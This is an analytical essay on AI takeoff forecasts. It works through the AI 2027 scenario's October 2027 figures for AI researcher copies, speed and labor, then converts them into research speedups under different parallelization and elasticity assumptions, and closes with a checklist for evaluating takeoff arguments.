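Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers what the assessment shows about each of three stages in the feedback loop. The evidence that more capable AI supplies more research labor is much stronger than he had thought. He changed his mind only slightly about whether more labor produces more research. A speedup of about 2x from labor rules out the view that compute was already the binding limit, but compute could still become the limit a little later. Similarly, a multiplier of 1.7x is too high for an elasticity of 0.3, which allows at most about 1.3x, but is consistent with an elasticity of 0.5. Davidson sees modest evidence of higher returns in the last stage, from research to better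 models, because reinforcement learning made some gains easier than before.

METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The compounding argument depends on this finding more than any other, but outsiders have to take it largely on trust because Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks.

Even an explosion in AI research might not lead straight to superintelligence. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Tadepalli argues that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research, while people who expect superintelligence later mostly doubt the step from automated research to superintelligence. An AI that outperforms every AI researcher may still lack data from other fields, and collecting it could take years however fast the algorithms improve. METR's finding about training compute is also compatible with his argument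 that experiment compute drove part of the acceleration.

Forecasters who have seen the same public evidence still disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that, in a November debate, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

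## One published scenario worked through in every unit

In the scenario *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain runs 330,000 AI researchers in October 2027, each thinking 57 times as fast as a person. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published the scenario in April 2025. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI of this kind, though their median dates were somewhat later. In December 2025 they replaced the forecasting model behind it with one that includes growth in compute, which the old takeoff forecast left out. Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they had to fill in many details they considered individually unlikely. This section uses the October figures as an example to calculate with, not as anyone's current forecast.

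### The multiplier the authors derived

AI 2027 describes OpenBrain's pace with a progress multiplier that covers better algorithms but not larger training runs. At 50x, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in 50 weeks without it, counting the time spent on experiments.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) tried three methods and estimated a multiplier of 25x for AIs that match the best human researcher, work 30 times as fast and are 30 times as numerous as the company's human researchers.

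1. They guessed a separate speedup for each way the AIs could help, such as stopping failed experiments early, and multiplied the guesses. This gave 417x, which they thought was too high.
2. They started from an informal poll about compute and guessed that researchers at a leading lab would progress 40% as fast with a tenth of the compute. Someone who works 30 times faster has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the pace per hour of thought at 22% of normal, for a total of about 7x. (Their formula actually gives 26%, or nearly 8x.) They then multiplied by 3 for the extra workers, by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher, and by roughly a half for the blind spots that copies share. The result was 26x.
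3. They took a typical answer of 5x from Forethought's interviews with five researchers. They doubled it because the interviewers had asked about all AI progress, about half of which comes from compute, and multiplied by the same 2.5 for ability. This gave 24x.

The agreement between 26x and 24x is weaker evidence than it looks because both include the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The 90% ranges are also wide, at 8x to 139x and 5x to 112x.

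OpenBrain gets its first AI of this kind in August 2027. In November it gets a "superintelligent AI researcher", for which Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate 250x. The extra factor of ten comes from research taste. People in their survey thought a company with only the best researchers' taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one with median taste. The November AI's taste is two such steps beyond the best human's, which gives 3.25², or about 10.

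The scenario gives a multiplier of 50x for September. If the multiplier grew by the same factor each month from August to November, it would be 54x in September and about 116x in October.

Such a pace can't last long. In an example from *AI 2027*, the cost of training a model like GPT-4 has been halving every year, and a 100x multiplier would make it halve every 3.65 days. But the cost might halve only five to ten times before progress reaches a limit.

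### The month as speed, workers and labor

| Unit | October 2027 | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 57x | Given in the scenario |
| Human-equivalents | 18.8 million | 330,000 × 57 |
| Labor | about 1.6 million person-years | 18.8 million ÷ 12 |

Even the first row depends on the authors' assumption that people think at 10 words per second. With Steinhardt's estimate of 380 words per minute, the same AIs would be about 90 times as fast as a person.

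The number of workers also varies between the scenario and its supplements. The story's rounded figures for October are 300,000 researchers at 60x human speed, or 18 million human-equivalents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives a million copies at 50x for the end of the year, or 50 million human-equivalents.

The person-years in the third row are years of continuous thought. A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so October's labor equals nearly 7 million ordinary working years. Lifland would raise the 7x in his and Kokotajlo's second method to about 10x because AIs don't sleep, while Kokotajlo would keep it at 7x.

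### Byrnes's argument from person-years

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes used the labor figure to argue that the scenario makes superintelligence look too hard to invent. The 1.6 million person-years of work done in October alone would take a team of 100 people almost 16,000 years. Byrnes estimated that the whole path to superintelligence might take 100 of the best human researchers tens of thousands of years, and asked what they would be doing every day.

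One of the scenario's authors replied that this depends on the parallelization penalty λ, which determines how much extra workers help. If λ is 0.48, 330,000 researchers are worth 100 researchers working 50 times faster, rather than 3,300 times faster, and October's work would take the team of 100 only about 250 years. With λ at 0.4 it would take about 120 years, and at 0.55 about 410. The AIs also get only one month's worth of experiments, however long they think.

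Kokotajlo and Lifland's other estimates support this reply. Their medians for the time people would need to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence add up to about 118 years. Their figures imply a team of about 1,700 researchers, so the work would take about 200,000 person-years. OpenBrain's AIs do eight times that much thinking in October, but superintelligence doesn't arrive until December. Kokotajlo and Lifland must be assuming that a person-year of AI labor adds far less than a person-year from the human team.

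The reply doesn't fully answer Byrnes, though. A hundred people working for 250 years is still 25,000 person-years. Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI than today's language models. Once that kind of AI can do anything important, he thinks, dozens or hundreds of person-years of research might be enough to reach superintelligence. The author who replied thought it would take at least thousands. They disagree about how hard superintelligence is to invent, and a better estimate of λ wouldn't settle that.

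### Converting labor into research progress

Converting the October figures into a pace of research requires a human team for comparison. If that team has 1,000 people, OpenBrain has 330 AI researchers for each person. Raising 330 to the power λ and multiplying by 57 gives the equivalent serial speedup. The table then applies Redwood Research's labor exponent of 0.55, with experiment compute unchanged. The fourth column assumes that algorithms account for two thirds of ordinary AI progress. The last column replaces the Cobb-Douglas function with a CES function, using an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.5 and a compute weight of 0.45.

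| λ | Serial equivalent | Research speedup, Cobb-Douglas | AI progress multiplier, Cobb-Douglas | Research speedup, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 580x | 33x | 22x | 2.2x |
| 0.55 | 1,380x | 53x | 36x | 2.2x |
| 1 | 18,800x | 224x | 150x | 2.2x |

With λ at 0.55, OpenBrain does more than four years' worth of research at the normal pace in October if Cobb-Douglas holds, but only a little over two months' worth if σ is 0.5. In the second case, λ makes almost no difference because OpenBrain already has far more labor than its experiments can use.

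The 53x is close to the authors' 50x for September, but this doesn't confirm either number. In their second method, a 30-fold rise in speed gives 7x and a 30-fold rise in workers gives another 3x. These guesses imply a labor exponent of about 0.57 and a λ of about 0.56, almost the same as those in the middle row. Kwa also notes that the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo and Lifland belong to, assumes something similar to Cobb-Douglas for labor and compute.

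Other reasonable changes to the inputs have much smaller effects than σ.

| Change to the middle row | Research speedup, Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|
| None | 53x |
| Human team of 1,700 | 45x |
| Human team of 10,000 | 27x |
| Four copies needed for each working researcher | 35x |
| AIs as good as the best researcher, but with shared blind spots | 66x |

The fourth row reflects a distinction between copies and agents. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat 200,000 copies as equivalent to 50,000 agents because an agent may use several copies at once, for example to try a task several times and keep the best result. Counting each copy as a researcher may therefore overstate the number of researchers by a factor of four.

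### Where the formulas stop being reliable

Multiplying copies by speed and dividing by 12 is safe at any scale, but the later steps rely on exponents that Greenblatt trusts only for changes of less than about 30x. The 57x speedup alone exceeds that limit, and the serial equivalents in the table are between 19 and more than 600 times the limit. Kokotajlo and Lifland had a similar worry about their own poll, which asked about a tenfold cut in compute. They were willing to extend the answers to a 30-fold cut but thought 100-fold was too far.

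Trammell's proposed limit on parallel research could also apply. If OpenBrain's tools could make use of only 30,000 researchers, the 53x would fall to 26x, and the other 300,000 researchers would add nothing.

The 2.2x isn't a safe lower estimate either. It assumes that σ stays at 0.5 while labor grows more than a thousandfold, and nobody has measured σ anywhere near that range. It also assumes that the AIs learn no more from each experiment than people would. If they learned more, the ceiling would be higher.

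OpenBrain's experiment compute also doesn't stay fixed. In AI 2027's compute projections, experiments take 14% of the company's compute in early 2027 and 35% by the end of the year. If AI causes this shift, the multiplier should include its effect. With 2.5 times the experiment compute, the 53x rises to about 81x, and the 2.2x to about 5.5x.

### What FLOP and time horizons add

The FLOP figures show how little experiment compute each unit of labor gets. OpenBrain averages 15 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2027, of which about 5.3 million go to experiments. That would be 5,300 chips per person for a human team of 1,000, but it is only about a quarter of a chip each for 18.8 million human-equivalents. This shortage determines whether the multiple is 53x or 2.2x, and it can't be seen from the speed or number of workers.

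FLOP also provides a check on the number of workers. OpenBrain's compute budget for the quarter is 4 × 10^28 FLOP, and 6% of it goes to running AI researchers. October's third of that is 8 × 10^26, or about 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP per second for each human-equivalent. That is roughly a sixtieth of the 10^15 that the authors use for a human brain. At the brain's rate, the same chips could run only about 300,000 human-equivalents. (The *Compute Forecast* bases the number of copies on memory bandwidth instead of FLOP.)

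The comparison reverses for learning. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI needs about 4,000 times as much computation as a person to learn the same skills. *AI 2027* puts a person's first 30 years at 10^24 FLOP, so the AI needs 4 × 10^27 FLOP to learn as much, and 4 × 10^28 FLOP to learn ten lifetimes of knowledge. A forecaster who used one brain-based conversion rate for both training and running the AI would be badly wrong about at least one of them.

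The same footnote appears to contain a mistake. It gives OpenBrain 100 million H100-equivalents, but the *Compute Forecast* gives it 12 million in that quarter and projects 100 million for the whole world at the end of the year. With 100 million chips, OpenBrain can finish the largest of these training runs in about three weeks, as the authors describe. With 12 million, running as efficiently, it would need about 25 weeks. That would delay the new AI by about five months, in a scenario that takes only four months to go from a superhuman researcher to superintelligence.

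Every row of the conversion table depends on the assumption that the AIs can do the whole job, which time horizons can help test. METR's latest measurements put the 50% horizon at about one working week in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months. On that trend, it would reach about eight working weeks by October 2027. If projects longer than that made up 5% of research hours and people still had to do them at the old pace, research could go at most 20 times faster, even with 330,000 AIs. The scenario avoids this limit because its AI is better than any human at AI research. Someone who doubts that such an AI could have a horizon of only eight weeks has reason to dispute the date at which 330,000 researchers become available, rather than the 57x.

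### A checklist for any takeoff argument

1. Find the date of the forecast and check whether its authors have revised it. Separate what they predict from details they added to complete a story.
2. Write down the number of copies and the speed separately. If you have only their product, ask for one of them, because 1,000 workers at normal speed and 20 workers at 50x can lead to very different results.
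3. Ask what "times faster" measures. It could be tokens, thoughts or finished tasks, and a figure for finished tasks may already include waiting.
4. Identify the human team in the comparison, its hours and its ability. Check how many copies it takes to replace one member.
5. Apply λ to the number of workers and never to their speed. Try at least 0.4 and 0.55, and ask whether anything limits how many can work together.
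6. Calculate the research speedup with σ at both 0.5 and 1. If only one of the results supports the conclusion, look for the author's evidence about σ.
7. Compare each input with the largest change for which anyone has evidence. Treat a labor increase above about 30x as speculation, even if the formula gives an exact answer.
8. Add up the chips used for training, experiments and AI workers. The total should not exceed what the company owns or rents.
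9. Estimate the share of the work that the AIs can't do. One divided by that share is the most that research can speed up while people do the rest at their old pace.
10. Check whether the final number describes research, algorithms or all AI progress. Then ask how long that pace could last as ideas get harder to find.
11. Use the same assumptions to calculate how fast AI should be improving today, and compare the answer with measured progress.
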